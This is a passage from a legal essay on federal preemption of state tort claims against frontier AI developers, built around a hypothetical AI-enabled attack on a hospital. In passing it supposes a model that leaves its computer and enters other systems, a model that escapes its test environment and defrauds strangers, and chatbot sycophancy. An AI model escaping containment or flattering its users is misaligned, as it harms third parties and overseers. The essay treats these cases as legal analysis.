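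Describing a dangerous ability in a card is risky for the developer because the card proves that the developer knew about it. A warning also does not excuse a bad design. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of product liability law that many state courts consult, a manufacturer should adopt a reasonable safer design rather than warn about the danger that remains without it. If an identity check would have kept the criminals out, the developer could not defend itself against the stroke patient's claim by pointing to a paragraph about cyber risk.

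### If a federal agency approved the documents

Congress could change this by requiring an agency to approve system cards or safety frameworks before a release. The effect on the patients would depend on whether the developer could strengthen an approved document without the agency's permission, and on how Congress worded any preemption clause.

| What the statute provides | Claim that the developer should have warned | Claim about design or release | Closest case |
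|---|---|---|---|
| The agency approves the document, but the developer may strengthen it at once; no preemption clause | Survives unless a fully informed agency had refused the warning | Survives | *Wyeth*, *Albrecht* |
| The agency approves the document, and the developer needs permission to change it; no preemption clause | Probably fails | Probably survives, since the developer can still change the model | *Mensing* |
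| The agency approves the document, and a clause bars different or additional disclosure requirements | Fails | Probably survives | *Durnell* |
| The agency approves the model, and a clause bars any different or additional safety requirement | Fails | Probably fails | *Riegel* |

Release claims would be most vulnerable if the agency approved the model itself. Even without a preemption clause, a developer could cite *Bartlett* to argue that a state may not punish it for selling what a federal agency had allowed it to sell. The patients would answer that approval allowed the developer to release the model but did not require it to. They could add that the developer should have built better safeguards before applying for approval. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a similar argument in *Yates v. Ortho-McNeil-Janssen Pharmaceuticals* (2015), a suit by a woman who had a stroke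 while using a contraceptive patch. The court found the argument too speculative because she could only guess whether the FDA would have approved a different patch and whether she would have used it. The hospital patients would have to make comparable guesses about a different model.

An approval system could also turn an agency's inaction into a federal decision. Under the 1938 drug statute, an application took effect 60 days after filing if the FDA did nothing. Suppose Congress copied that rule for AI safety frameworks and added a preemption clause like the one in the pesticide statute. An understaffed agency might let a framework take effect without reviewing it. The developer would then argue that it had to follow the framework exactly and that a jury could not require more. The patients would quote Kavanaugh's remarks about the EPA's "considered judgment" and reply that the agency had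 made no judgment. The statute's text would probably favour the developer, so regulatory inaction could defeat a warning claim much more easily than it can today. Congress could prevent this by giving preemptive effect only to written findings on the particular hazard.

### Whom a developer could warn

The stroke patient could not have acted on a warning, and warning the model's users about its hacking ability would have told the criminals what they could use it for.

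Drug law offers a partial model, since a drug's warnings are mostly for the clinician and not the patient. The developer could likewise have told hospitals' security staff which kinds of attack had worked in its tests, so that they could separate their networks and practice working with paper records. Before the release, it could also have privately told software firms about the flaws the model could exploit, so that they had time to fix them.

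Under the *Restatement*, a manufacturer's duty to warn after a sale depends partly on whether it can identify the people at risk, whether they are probably unaware of the danger, and whether they can act on a warning. Hospitals are easy to identify, but it is harder to call them unaware when the FBI has published a notice about AI-driven attacks on critical infrastructure. The patients would have to show that the developer knew something more specific than the public did, and that sharing it would have made a difference. If the warning should have gone to a software firm, the patients would need to prove that the firm would have fixed the flaw and that the hospital would have installed the fix in time. Bartlett's warning claim failed because her doctor had not read the label, and the patients' claim could fail for a similar reason, since many hospital security teams have a backlog of unread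 alerts.

An approval statute could also block private warnings. Mensing and Demahy argued that the generic manufacturers could have written to doctors directly. The Court accepted the FDA's view that such letters count as labelling and had to match the approved text. If an AI statute defined a safety disclosure that broadly, a developer might need the agency's permission to email a warning to hospitals.

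The developer might also blame the hospital for ignoring a warning. Wyeth similarly blamed the physician assistant, who had given Levine more than the recommended dose and kept injecting after she complained of pain, but the jury did not accept that this relieved Wyeth of responsibility.

A warning claim suits a business customer better than it suits the stroke patient. Suppose the developer's tests showed that its model sometimes left the computer it was working on and entered other systems, and the developer sold the model to a billing company without mentioning this. If the model then got from the billing company into the hospital's network, the billing company would have been the obvious party to warn, and it could have kept the model on an isolated machine. The patients' case would then resemble Levine's, with the billing company in place of the clinic. When criminals use the model deliberately,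 the patients have a better claim about the safeguards or the release, because the developer could have improved the safeguards or held the model back without relying on anyone to read a warning.

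## Telling a failure to act from a decision not to act

Both sides in the hospital case would accept that an agency's failure to act does not bar state tort claims. After *Sprietsma*, they would also have to accept that a federal decision that nobody should regulate a hazard can preempt state law. They would dispute which of these had happened, because many agency records contain something in between, such as an abandoned proposal, an official's letter or a promise by the industry.

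To classify such a record, a judge has to ask whether any of the agency's actions has the force of law. One of the clearest answers came from a suit over canned tuna.

### The tuna letter

Deborah Fellner alleged that she lived almost entirely on Chicken of the Sea tuna from 1999 to 2004 and contracted severe mercury poisoning. She sued the producer, Tri-Union Seafoods, in New Jersey for failing to warn her. The FDA could have set a binding limit for mercury in fish, but never did. It published advice for pregnant women, nursing mothers and young children, and gave its staff a guideline for acting against fish with more than one part per million of mercury. Its commissioner also wrote to California's attorney general, who was suing Tri-Union over the same missing warning, saying that federal policy barred his suit.

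A federal trial judge dismissed Fellner's claim, reasoning that these documents amounted to a "pervasive regulatory scheme". The Third Circuit reversed that decision in *Fellner v. Tri-Union Seafoods, L.L.C.* (2008). Judge Walter Stapleton wrote that "nothing short of federal law" can displace state law. Advice to consumers binds nobody, and the guideline did not declare fish below the limit safe. He could find no case in which a letter had displaced state law without coming from an agency proceeding or imposing a duty on anyone. The FDA worried about frightening people off fish, but he thought Tri-Union could have met that concern by warning only against eating tuna very often.

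An agency can sometimes displace state law without a full public rulemaking. Stapleton accepted that an order issued after a formal proceeding can bind the states, as can some decisions that apply a federal standard to particular facts. *Albrecht* later took a similar view of drug labels. But Stapleton insisted on some regular procedure, because it makes officials answerable for displacing state law and gives some protection to the people who will lose their rights.

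Stapleton then looked for decisions not to regulate that had displaced state law, and found only two kinds. In some cases, a comprehensive federal scheme had deliberately left part of its field unregulated. In others, Congress or an agency had announced by law or regulation that a subject was to stay unregulated. He found no support for the idea that an informal explanation could make a bare refusal to regulate count as either kind.

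In April 2009 the Supreme Court declined to review the ruling (Carvajal and Fleder, 2009, *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Tuna Warning Preemption Case*). *Fellner* therefore binds only the federal courts of the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. Other courts have reached similar results. In 1990 the Seventh Circuit refused to let the Rural Electrification Administration, the lender in *Arkansas Electric*, displace state law with a letter issued without the required procedure.

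### A refused petition

In 2015 a Jeep Grand Cherokee ran into Melissa Varela's stopped car, injuring her and killing her four-year-old daughter, Vivian. The Jeep had no automatic emergency braking. Chrysler made the system standard on two versions of that model and optional on two others, including this one. Varela sued, and Chrysler answered that in January 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, had refused a petition to make the system compulsory.

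The automatic braking case is a closer parallel to AI than the propeller case, since it involves new software-driven technology, voluntary industry commitments and a regulator reluctant to write rules too early. In *Varela v. FCA US LLC* (2022), Chrysler quoted NHTSA's remark that a mandate might hold back innovation. The Arizona Supreme Court noted that the remark came from the background section of NHTSA's decision not to issue a rule. In its analysis, NHTSA instead reasoned that its safety ratings and the carmakers' promises would bring about the same benefits as a rule, that a rule could take three years or longer, and that it had more urgent work. None of these reasons implied that automatic brakes should not be required, so the court let the suit go ahead. It also overruled *Dashi v. Nissan* (2019), in which an Arizona appeals court had found a similar claim preempted.

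Later events support the justices' reading. Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* recounts that, after Congress told it to act, NHTSA issued a rule in May 2024 requiring automatic braking on new cars and light trucks by September 2029. Chrysler had asked the court to treat NHTSA's earlier judgement about timing as a settled policy.

Arizona's test is slightly more favourable to defendants than the Third Circuit's. The Arizona Supreme Court said that the lack of a regulation did not by itself defeat Chrysler's defence, and that an agency's explanation for refusing to regulate can displace state law if it conveys an "authoritative" message. Under *Fellner*, the Third Circuit would require that message to appear in an existing law or regulation. If an agency had published only a careful explanation of its refusal to regulate, an AI developer might therefore have a defence in Arizona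 but not in the Third Circuit.

### Six kinds of inaction

These rulings, and the Supreme Court cases behind them, make it possible to rank forms of regulatory inaction by how much the agency has done that a verdict could contradict.

| Kind of inaction | What it would look like for AI | Governing precedent | Likely result for a negligence claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No power to act | CAISI tests a model but cannot order changes | *Louisiana Public Service Commission* | Goes ahead |
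| 2. Power never used | The FTC could treat weak safeguards as an unfair practice and never does | *Myrick*, *Fellner* | Goes ahead |
| 3. Rule proposed, then left pending or withdrawn | Commerce proposes a rule for developers and drops it | *Ray* (the tug rule), *Sprietsma* | Goes ahead, unless the withdrawal amounts to a refusal on rung 5 |
| 4. Enforcement discretion or a voluntary accord | The White House accord | *Fellner*, *Varela* | Goes ahead |
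| 5. Reasoned formal refusal to regulate | An agency with rulemaking power publishes a decision not to require a safeguard | *Sprietsma*, *Arkansas Electric* | Depends on the agency's reasons |
| 6. Model reviewed and allowed to proceed | An agency must approve a model before release | *Riegel*, *Wyeth* | Fails if a preemption clause covers safety requirements; otherwise probably goes ahead |

Suppose the attack on the hospital system caused $1.2 billion of harm, and the patients' negligence claim rests on a single omission. Two rival developers required users to prove their identity before using their models' strongest hacking abilities, and this developer did not. The rivals' practice is good evidence that the check was feasible and that a reasonable developer would have used it. It is much weaker evidence about preemption, at least on the lower rungs.

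CAISI had tested the model and raised no objection, but it had no power to require an identity check. Its silence was therefore not a decision against requiring one, and the claim goes ahead. An agency limited to catastrophic risk, as the FRONTIER Act defines it, might have no power over a smaller attack but could have power over this one, which caused $1.2 billion in losses. Somewhat perversely, the developer would then have a better chance of a defence after the larger disaster, because an agency can only make decisions about risks it has authority over. Even so, this attack might fall outside the definition, which counts property damage, because much of the $1.2 billion might be medical costs and lost income.

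The patients had difficulty relying on *Myrick* because a court, not the regulator, had removed the braking standard. *Fellner* avoids that difficulty because the FDA was free to regulate mercury in tuna. It studied the subject for years and made no rule, and Fellner could still sue. If the FTC had held workshops on AI-assisted hacking and never brought a case, the stroke patient could still sue too.

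Suppose the Commerce Department had proposed mandatory identity checks and then withdrawn the proposal. A pending proposal would not have bound the developer. In *Ray*, Washington State kept its tug rule while the Coast Guard was still considering one. Withdrawing the proposal would leave the law as it was. In *O'Hara v. General Motors* (2007), the Fifth Circuit allowed a suit over a car's window glass although NHTSA had abandoned work on a rule for stronger glazing.

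But a withdrawal notice contains reasons, and a developer could try to argue that they amount to a refusal. In July 2025, federal agencies withdrew a proposal to require speed limiters on heavy trucks. In their Federal Register notice (2025), they reported that they had been unable to estimate the effect on the number of crashes. According to Overdrive's *Speed limiter mandate gets the axe*, they also cited gaps in their data and concerns about federalism, the division of power between Washington and the states. A truck maker would struggle to use those reasons to bar state suits. Missing data was the Coast Guard's reason in the propeller case, and it would be strange to displace state law in the name of federalism. If Commerce had instead found that identity checks made software less safe, the patients would face the harder argument on rung 5.

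The developer had signed the White House accord and kept to it. The accord is not binding, and the court in *Varela* gave no preemptive effect to similar promises by carmakers. An FTC instruction to its staff to leave frontier developers alone would not help the developer either, since the FDA's enforcement guideline did not help Tri-Union. A formal FTC order against this developer would be different because it would have legal force. If the order forbade it to collect identity documents, perhaps for privacy reasons, the developer could not have obeyed both the order and the state duty.

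A reasoned refusal to regulate can bar a state claim, depending on the reason. Suppose again that CAISI has rulemaking power and publishes a final decision not to require identity checks. If its reason was cost or delay, the patients could still sue, as the Williamsons and Varela could. If its reason was that the checks would do more harm than good, a verdict for the patients would penalise the developer for omitting checks the agency had found harmful on balance. The patients' claim would then probably fail in Arizona. In the Third Circuit, it would depend on whether the judges accepted a published refusal as law.

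If the agency chose not to act because it wanted developers to try different safeguards, the rivals' practice becomes important. The developer would argue that identity checks are one of the safeguards being tried, and that a verdict against it would end the experiment. The patients would do better to argue that the developer had no safeguard of comparable strength than that it had to copy its rivals, because a duty to have some adequate safeguard leaves developers free to choose among several.

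No federal body approves models today, so the rung for a model reviewed and allowed to proceed is currently the same as the bottom one. If Congress created an approval system, the result would depend on the preemption clause, much as it would for a failure to warn. A clause as broad as the one for medical devices would probably defeat the negligence claim, regardless of the rivals' identity checks. The claim would probably survive if the clause covered only disclosure or if there were no clause.

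Michael Herz, a law professor, argues in The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026) that the *Durnell* decision depended on the details of one provision. In his view, the majority did not hold that a federal finding of safety always stops states from imposing liability.

### What Loper Bright changes

A developer with little evidence that the agency decided not to act might ask the agency to tell the court that state claims conflict with federal policy. Under the Supreme Court's *Chevron* decision, judges often had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) and told judges to decide for themselves what statutes mean.

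*Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) separates an agency's claim to legal authority, which courts review under *Loper Bright*, from the reasonableness of its policy, which they review under a different test. In the hospital case, a judge would decide without deference whether a statute let CAISI displace state tort law. If CAISI had found that identity checks would push users towards foreign models, the judge would still give that finding some respect.

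*Loper Bright* matters less when an agency merely states its opinion that state claims conflict with its policy. Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), courts already gave such opinions only as much weight as their reasoning deserved, as the court in *Fellner* did with the tuna letter. *Loper Bright* left *Skidmore* in place, although Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Courts Wrestling With Agency Leeway After Chevron's End* (2025) found that appeals courts disagree on how much weight it requires.

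John Durnell relied on *Loper Bright* to argue that the EPA's registration procedures went beyond its statute, so its label approvals could not bar his claim. Monsanto (2026) replied that, on his theory, *Loper Bright* had silently overruled decades of preemption law. The Supreme Court rejected Durnell's argument because Congress had expressly told the EPA to make rules and to determine whether each label complied. Before the ruling, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which usually sides with business, had made the related point that neither *Bates* nor *Riegel* rested on *Chevron*.

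So *Loper Bright* offers little help against a decision that Congress clearly assigned to an agency. It matters more where the agency's power is doubtful, as it nearly always is for frontier AI. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the FTC to explain when Section 5 might override state AI laws. If the commission announced that Section 5 also ruled out tort suits like the patients', a judge would interpret the statute independently and find nothing in it about tort suits against AI developers. State judges would do the same, since *Loper Bright* is relevant in state courts when a case involves federal law (Craig 2025).

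It may also weaken *Bethlehem Steel*, one of the developer's older authorities. That was a labour case, and a later labour doctrine, *Garmon*, requires courts to leave to the National Labor Relations Board any claim that federal labour law even arguably covers. According to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Monsanto, Loper Bright, and Preemption*, Judge Whitney Hermandorfer of the Sixth Circuit recently described *Garmon* as on "shaky footing". A court that shares those doubts is unlikely to extend the labour cases to AI.

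In a separate opinion in *Durnell* that no other justice joined, Justice Thomas doubted that agency action counts as "Laws" under the Supremacy Clause, since only Congress and the president can make a law. He still thought states should probably not force companies to contradict federal action that courts treat as binding.

### Reasons written afterwards

Agencies can supply reasons after a lawsuit has begun, as the FDA did in the tuna litigation. The court in *Fellner* observed that the commissioner's letter bore a "striking resemblance" to one that a lawyer for the canned tuna industry had sent the FDA's chief counsel to request such a letter. The FDA had never before expressed the view in the commissioner's letter, which dismayed more than a few people inside the agency, according to FDA Law Blog's *On Tuna, Methylmercury, and Preemption, FDA's Net Comes up Empty* (2008). The letter still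 influenced courts for a while. A California trial judge cited it in ruling against the attorney general, and the New Jersey judge relied on it too.

An agency can also disclaim preemption after the fact. The Arizona justices drew support from a notice that NHTSA published in March 2020, five years after Varela's crash, which said the agency did not intend a proposed rule on automated vehicles to displace tort law. If a late letter cannot help a manufacturer, it is not obvious that a late notice should count against one. The best answer is that the defendant has to prove that a federal policy exists, and a disclaimer only confirms that it has failed to, whereas a letter would be offered as the missing proof. But an administration hostile to developers could still use a disclaimer to cast doubt on a policy that its predecessor had recorded fairly clearly.

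The government's legal position also changes. Herz notes that the Biden administration's Justice Department thought federal law did not preempt state Roundup claims, and by 2026 the government was supporting Monsanto, although the EPA had not changed its view of the cancer risk.

Under a general rule of administrative law from *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), an agency can defend its own action only with the reasons it gave at the time. The same rule would suit preemption. A judge in the hospital case could rely only on what the agency had published before the developer released the model, and treat later letters and briefs as argument. The agency could still make a new decision with new reasons, through a proper procedure, and that decision might bar later claims. A 1999 executive order tells agencies to give state officials notice and a chance to take part before displacing state law by rule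 or adjudication, but a president can revoke the order, and it gives injured people no right to sue.

### When the record is secret

National security review creates a worse problem because a judge may have no record to read. Suppose the developer gave the government early access for classified testing under the June 2026 order, heard no objection, and now says officials privately concluded that identity checks were a bad idea.

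As the law stands, a developer's defence that a secret federal conclusion preempts the claims should fail. Chrysler had to prove preemption in Arizona, and the developer would have to prove it here with a document it could not produce. Even if it could produce the document, the agencies that run the process have no power to approve or reject safeguards. A secret conclusion also lacks what Stapleton wanted from a binding decision, because neither the states nor the patients would have known of it or been able to object. Federal law normally protects people from general rules that an agency should have published but did not. That protection would not settle the point, because the statute exempts properly classified material.

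The state-secrets privilege is the greater danger to the patients. A case usually continues without the evidence the government withholds, but some federal appeals courts will dismiss a suit if the privilege deprives the defendant of a valid defence. The developer might then escape the claim without proving that federal law displaced it, and the patients would not learn whether the secret record supported the defence.

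If Congress gave the reviewers real power, it could reduce this risk by requiring a public decision, with any classified detail in an annex. The public part would need to name the hazard, the safeguard officials considered and their reason for rejecting it. For example, officials could explain that they rejected identity checks because the checks would shut out volunteer software maintainers. An attacker would learn very little from that explanation, and a state judge could apply it.

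## The case for one national standard

Present law gives developers little basis for arguing that federal inaction bars state tort claims. Congress could change that by passing a statute that bars claims over any hazard federal officials have not acted on. Few people argue for exactly that rule, but many argue that AI needs one set of national rules that should override state law, and anyone defending the broader bar would rely on their reasons.

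The Trump administration takes the broadest position. In November 2025 Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its recommendations, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. They would stop states from regulating AI development at all, and from penalising developers "for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". The criminals who attacked the hospital are third parties of that kind.

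The technology industry praised the plan because it would preempt state laws on developers' liability without creating a new agency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). Digital Health Insights reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who joined the White House, had previewed the liability proposal in public remarks. His position matched that of Silicon Valley investors, who say broad liability would discourage investment in AI.

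### One model for every state

A developer usually serves customers in every state with the same model. If an Ohio jury finds the model's safeguards too weak, keeping a separate Ohio version makes little sense, so the developer changes the model for everyone, and the Ohio verdict determines the safeguards in Texas too.

Policy analyst Adam Thierer, in testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, told Congress that statutes in one or two large states could force companies nationwide to comply with "the most aggressive regulatory baseline". Untereiner (2007), a lawyer who testified for the US Chamber of Commerce, had already applied the same reasoning to lawsuits. In *Preserving The Vital Role Of Preemption In Our Constitutional Scheme*, he argued that a single federal rule lowers the cost of doing business and makes it easier for small firms to enter a market. He also cited Justice Breyer's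 observation that it would be anomalous to give one jury more power than a state's own legislature and agencies.

Neil Chilson points out in *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* (Out of Control, 2026) that companies can comply with most state AI laws without touching the model, through account settings, output filters and similar controls. Developers can vary these controls by state, which helps with chatbots but much less with frontier hazards. Blocking every Nebraskan from a model's hacking abilities would not protect a Nebraska hospital from an attacker in another state or country. To avoid liability to the hospital's patients, the developer would have to change what it offers everywhere. The uniformity argument is therefore stronger for these hazards than for most of the AI harms that states have legislated about.

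The need for one national standard is a weaker reason to bar state tort claims than its advocates suggest. A developer that loses a tort suit must pay damages, but it can leave its model unchanged if it thinks a safeguard would do more harm than good. Other products sold nationwide also face state tort claims. Wyeth sold the drug Phenergan under one label in every state, and the Supreme Court still let Diana Levine keep her award. Pesticide makers have more protection because the federal pesticide statute has a preemption clause.

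### What a jury does not see

Schwartz and Silverman (2010) make the argument about juries most fully in *Preemption of State Common Law by Federal Agency Action*. Both worked at a law firm that defends manufacturers, and the article began as a white paper for an industry group, the Product Liability Advisory Council. They argue that an agency reads the scientific literature, takes public comments and sets a standard with all users in mind. A jury, in their account, hears two lawyers argue about one alleged defect after somebody has been hurt, and the thousands of people who benefited from the product are not in the courtroom.

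They also argue that nobody can rank designs simply from less safe to more safe. Federal workplace rules required forklifts to have a driver-operated horn but let employers decide whether to add other alarms, because extra alarms distract and endanger people in some workplaces. Injured workers argued that manufacturers should have fitted more alarms, and courts in New Jersey and Pennsylvania held those claims preempted.

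In the hospital case, the jury would see the stroke patient but not a second hospital whose engineers had used the same model a month earlier to find and fix a security hole in their network. A verdict that pushed the developer to refuse such requests might have protected the first hospital but left the second vulnerable.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked in the Trump administration in 2025, put the complaint more bluntly before he took that job. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* (2025), an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes a San Francisco jury's award of $289 million to Dewayne Johnson, a school groundskeeper who developed cancer after a broken hose soaked him in Roundup. Ball asks why juries keep finding dangers in products that expert regulators consider safe. He writes that everyone would think it absurd if the EPA had called Roundup a carcinogen and a jury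 had declared it harmless.

The Roundup example is less one-sided than Ball presents it. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified Roundup's active ingredient as probably carcinogenic in 2015, so Johnson's jury sided with one group of experts against others. Judges later cut his award to about $21 million.

Schwartz and Silverman's main example has a similar weakness. They say that preemption probably saved lives by defeating suits that would have forced carmakers to put early airbags in every car. Those airbags did kill people, and by April 2000 the government had confirmed 158 deaths, 92 of them children. But the Supreme Court decided *Geier* in 2000, after the government itself had required airbags in all new cars, so preemption could have saved lives only through lower courts' earlier dismissals of similar suits.

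Negligence law does allow a jury to consider people who are not in court. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, argues in the Yale Journal on Regulation that negligence is well suited to general-purpose AI models, partly because it takes account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to others. The developer could call the second hospital's engineers as witnesses, but jurors might not give their testimony much weight with the stroke patient sitting in front of them. In a discussion of negligence suits against AI companies, the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy notes the fear that juries will side with injured people against large corporations and find even the best possible design unreasonable.

 

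This argument for deference, though, applies where a federal agency has weighed the costs and benefits, not where it has been silent. If no agency has compared the costs of an identity check with its benefits, the jury is the only public body that has looked at the question. A Lawfare essay on frontier AI takes this view, favoring regulation over tort law if forced to choose but supporting tort law to help fill the gap until there is meaningful regulation.

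### Secrets and the cost of delay

Federal officials can also read intelligence that a jury will never see. They might know that a hostile government is about to finish a model with the same hacking abilities, and that American hospitals need the developer's model now to find their security flaws first. A six-month delay for better safeguards could then lead to more deaths than an early release. The delay would seem harmless to the stroke patient's jury, because she would have been well if the developer had waited.

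Congress has accepted similar arguments before. It has preempted state laws on new technology for three main reasons, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025): to keep conflicting laws from fragmenting a national industry, to restrain states with unusual rules, and to draw on federal expertise, especially on national security.

The White House's own plan makes this argument hard to use. It calls for national security agencies to understand frontier models and prepare for the dangers, but recommends that Congress not create a body that could make rules about them. Officials would know the risks but have no power to decide what developers should do about them, so a jury would have no decision to defer to.

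Ball (2025) doubts that a more powerful agency would decide well. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, he predicts that a central regulator would tend to defer to companies that know more than it does, while professions threatened by AI would lobby it to slow the technology down. He also expects Congress to underfund it, as he says Congress has done with the bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips. Schwartz and Silverman's argument depends on an agency that weighs everything carefully, and Ball, who has worked out this side's position on AI in the most detail, does not expect one.

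### Verdicts as instructions

Schwartz and Silverman argue that manufacturers cannot tell from court decisions what to do next, because the decisions arrive one at a time, apply to past conduct and may conflict. An AI developer could face such a conflict if one jury faulted it for not checking users' identities and another, in a suit over leaked passports, faulted it for collecting them.

Ball adds that nearly all tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, which leaves few precedents, and that juries have awarded very different sums for similar injuries. He cites critics of modern product liability, including the law professor Richard Epstein and the writer Peter Huber, who compared the system to a casino. He also thinks the usual test, whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable, sets no limit on liability for AI, because people use intelligence in everything they do, including every crime.

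Some of this complaint applies to negligence law in general, since juries would still disagree if Congress created a federal negligence claim and sent every case to federal court. Developers also have more guidance than the complaint suggests. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary standards such as NIST's can carry legal weight even if no regulation backs them, because American courts ask what practice was reasonable.

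Ball's figures on cost are harder to dismiss. He reports that only about half of the money awarded in tort suits reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85 per cent under the federal programme that compensates people injured by vaccines. That is a reason to give the stroke patient a better way to claim, but under a bar with no compensation scheme she would receive nothing.

He also compares AI with the telephone network. People can't sue the phone company when a swindler uses its lines, and Ball thinks AI will become just as basic to everything else. He acknowledges that many of the industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in the country. An AI developer that wanted the same immunity without similar regulation would be asking for more than the phone company got. Ball thinks a developer should still face liability if, for example, its model escaped from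 its test environment and began defrauding strangers.

### Leaving an industry alone on purpose

Supporters of this view can answer that a lack of federal rules is sometimes a deliberate policy. When Congress deregulated airlines, for example, it barred state rules on fares to keep states from undoing that decision, as the Supreme Court explained in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992).

Ball wants Congress to show similar restraint with AI. In Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* (2025), he proposes a three-year "learning period" in which states could not impose new duties on developers in four areas, including algorithmic pricing and mental health. He thinks the technology is too new for anyone to know which rules it needs.

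The airline comparison helps the patients more than the developer. Congress deregulated airlines by statute, which an agency cannot do by failing to act. It deregulated fares but not safety. The Federal Aviation Administration still sets safety standards, airlines must carry insurance against claims for injury and death, and a passenger hurt in a crash can still sue. An AI law that removed injury suits without providing a safety regulator would go well beyond airline deregulation.

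An advocate might reply that the speed of AI releases affects safety, because defenders are racing attackers, and that lawsuits that slow releases would undo the federal policy. That is a reasonable argument to make to Congress, which could then write the policy into law.

### A standard with nothing in it

The most serious objection is that when the regulator is silent, there is no national standard to apply. Breyer illustrated his remark about juries with a federal rule requiring a two-inch wire in a hearing aid. A state agency could not then require a one-inch wire, and it would be odd to let a jury do so. Without the federal rule, the state agency and the jury could both require one inch, so the oddity disappears.

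The benefits Untereiner describes likewise come from Congress "prescribing a single set of uniform rules". The Carnegie Endowment found that when Congress preempts state law, it typically puts a federal rule in its place. Weil (2025) warns in *The Case for AI Liability* that preempting state AI law without a federal replacement would leave a "regulatory vacuum".

The White House answers that existing agencies and industry-led standards would fill the gap. But a developer that ignored an industry standard would face no penalty, and if the bar also covered lawsuits, the developer would not owe damages either.

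Ball answers the objection in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025), where he suggests that developers might accept a regulator, perhaps one like the FDA, in return for protection from suits. His private governance paper offers a voluntary version, in which developers certified by a licensed private body could not be sued over their customers' misuse. Both proposals largely concede the objection, since developers must meet a standard to earn protection.

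A defender of one national standard could also accept the objection and the result, which is that developers would owe the same thing in every state, namely whatever federal law requires, even if that is nothing. This position is coherent, but it leaves the stroke patient to bear the loss. Ball's own draft bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), rules this out by having Congress declare that companies must answer for "reasonably avoidable and preventable harm".

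Congress could bar only those claims that contradict an agency's published, reasoned decision about a particular safeguard. The argument about juries would still hold almost entirely, because the agency would have considered the second hospital. The argument from secrets would hold if officials could give a public reason without revealing the intelligence behind it. If the agency had ruled only on identity checks, the standard for those would be uniform, but juries could still differ over monitoring, filters and the release itself.

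The narrower rule would do least to address the complaint about unpredictable verdicts, since no agency will have ruled on most of what a developer does. Advocates of a broader bar would add that agencies take years to rule, while developers release new models within months. This is a real drawback of the narrower rule, but protecting developers while they wait for a decision would give them little reason to want one.

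### Statutes or lawsuits

Several people who want to preempt state AI laws would leave the hospital patients' claims alone. Lyons (2025), in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, objects to rules that single out AI and contrasts them with the general legal principles that govern harmful conduct everywhere. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents the bill as a way to give developers "clear rules of the road" and prevent a patchwork of state regulations on transparency, auditing and reporting, but does not mention injury suits. The National Law Review reported in January 2026 that Senator Marsha Blackburn's proposal would displace state laws on catastrophic risk and expressly keep the common law.

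Kevin Frazier argues in *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that both courts and states may lack the knowledge and consistency to set clear standards while safety practices are still changing.

Ball has moved from the second group towards the first. In early 2025 he called the twentieth-century expansion of liability a failure. That August, after reading the complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, he wrote in Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable* that he could see the case only as the tort system working as designed. He noted that none of the major AI statutes and bills he had in mind mentioned sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with its user, which he considered central to the case. Legislators had worried about hypothetical dangers and missed an actual one, which came to light through a lawsuit. He now wants Congress to guide judges in applying tort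 law to AI, without shielding developers from it.

In an undated essay for Big Think, he concedes that this leaves a gap in the uniformity argument, because tort doctrines differ between states just as statutes do. He accepts that for now, partly because judges can relax a rule as well as tighten it. In the nineteenth century, for example, courts in Northern states made farmers, rather than railway companies, build the fences that kept livestock off the tracks. He also concedes that liability is a weak deterrent against something like a pandemic, which would bankrupt the developer whatever precautions it took. But a large developer could pay damages for an attack that harmed patients at a few hospitals, so it would have reason to prevent one.

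The White House plan contains both positions. Its exception for generally applicable laws seems to protect negligence claims, although LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* warns that courts may well disagree about what the phrase means. The plan also bars penalizing developers for other people's crimes, which Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* describes as "something like a liability shield". Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*, sees a grey area between a developer's duty to design its model carefully and its responsibility for what others do with it.

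The stroke patient would say she is suing over the developer's own failure to check who was using its model, while the developer would say she is suing over someone else's crime. If Congress enacted the White House's language as written, her claim would depend on which description a judge accepted, whether or not any federal agency had ever considered the hazard.

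## The case for tort law as a backstop

A federal bar on state tort claims would remove the only general law that now requires developers to be careful with strangers. Ball, a critic of the tort system, still calls it America's default way of governing frontier AI. Its defenders argue that agencies are often slow, badly informed or too close to the companies they oversee, and that injured people should be able to hold a company to account in the meantime. They don't claim that juries write better rules than a competent agency.

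Vladeck (2008), in *The Emerging Threat of Regulatory Preemption*, made the case for tort law as a backstop when several federal agencies had begun to announce that their safety rules displaced state suits. The Titanic, one of his examples, obeyed British lifeboat rules written when the largest ship afloat was about a quarter of its size. It carried boats for roughly half the people on board, and about 1,500 died. If obeying the rules had been the owner's only duty, the owner would have done nothing wrong. An AI developer would be even better protected if an agency's inaction barred tort claims, since the developer would have no rules to obey.

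### Paying the injured

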